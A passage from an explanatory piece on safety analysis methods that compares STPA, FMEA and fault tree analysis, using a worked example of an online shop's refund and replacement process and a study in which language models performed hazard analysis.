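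Mylius also cites a pilot at Google as evidence that STPA need not take much effort. Two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in a service. Finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This estimate relies on hindsight, and the pilot examined the service's reliability, not a language model.

### Replies to the objection

Leveson's objection is weaker against fault trees than against FMEA. A fault tree can include events in which nothing has failed, such as a refund that is too small to need approval. An analyst can easily draw a tree for the problem with replacements once somebody has noticed it, but fault tree analysis provides no procedure for noticing it.

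STPA provides more help with that, but its four types work much like guide words, and the results depend on who applies them. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* illustrates this with language models as the analysts. The researchers derived 29 safety principles for tools that use AI to analyse hazards, then had such a tool analyse its own design and counted how many of the principles appeared in the result. A pair of strong models recovered 26 and a weaker pair recovered 15, even though the tool made both pairs consider all four types for every command.

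STPA also gives no probabilities. Leveson and Thomas argue that calculating them requires failures to be random, and that software and people don't fail randomly. But even a deterministic program, such as the faulty rule check, has a probability of failure on demand, because the demands vary.

The omission is partly deliberate, since STPA is a worst-case method. An unsafe control action stays on the list even if a safeguard would probably stop it. This prevents analysts from dismissing a danger because they trust a barrier too much. But the shop could not use the list to decide whether to lower the approval limit or close gaps in the rule check. It could rank the entries by possible loss, but an event that happens every week would rank no higher than one that causes the same loss once in a century.

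### Using the methods together

Sulaman and colleagues conclude that FMEA and STPA complement each other. Khlaaf similarly describes FMEA as a tool for component defects, to be used within a wider framework that covers the behaviour of the whole system. Mylius suggests using STPA to check an existing safety argument for omissions.

The shop could first use STPA to find that customers can receive both a refund and a replacement, then make that the top event of a new fault tree. Suppose 5% of requests end in a valid $60 refund for broken goods, and the warehouse has already sent a replacement in 30% of those cases. The probability of the top event is then 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015 per demand. With 1,000 requests a month, the shop would send both a refund and a replacement 15 times, at a cost of $900 in refunds.

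To prevent double payments, the warehouse program could add each replacement to the order record, and the rule check could block a refund if the record shows a replacement. If 5% of the entries arrive too late, the shop would still make 0.75 double payments a month on average, at a cost of $45.

The new connection is an ordinary component with a definite job, so an FMEA suits it well. One failure mode is that the entry arrives late. Another is that the program adds it to the wrong order, which would block a valid refund for a different customer.
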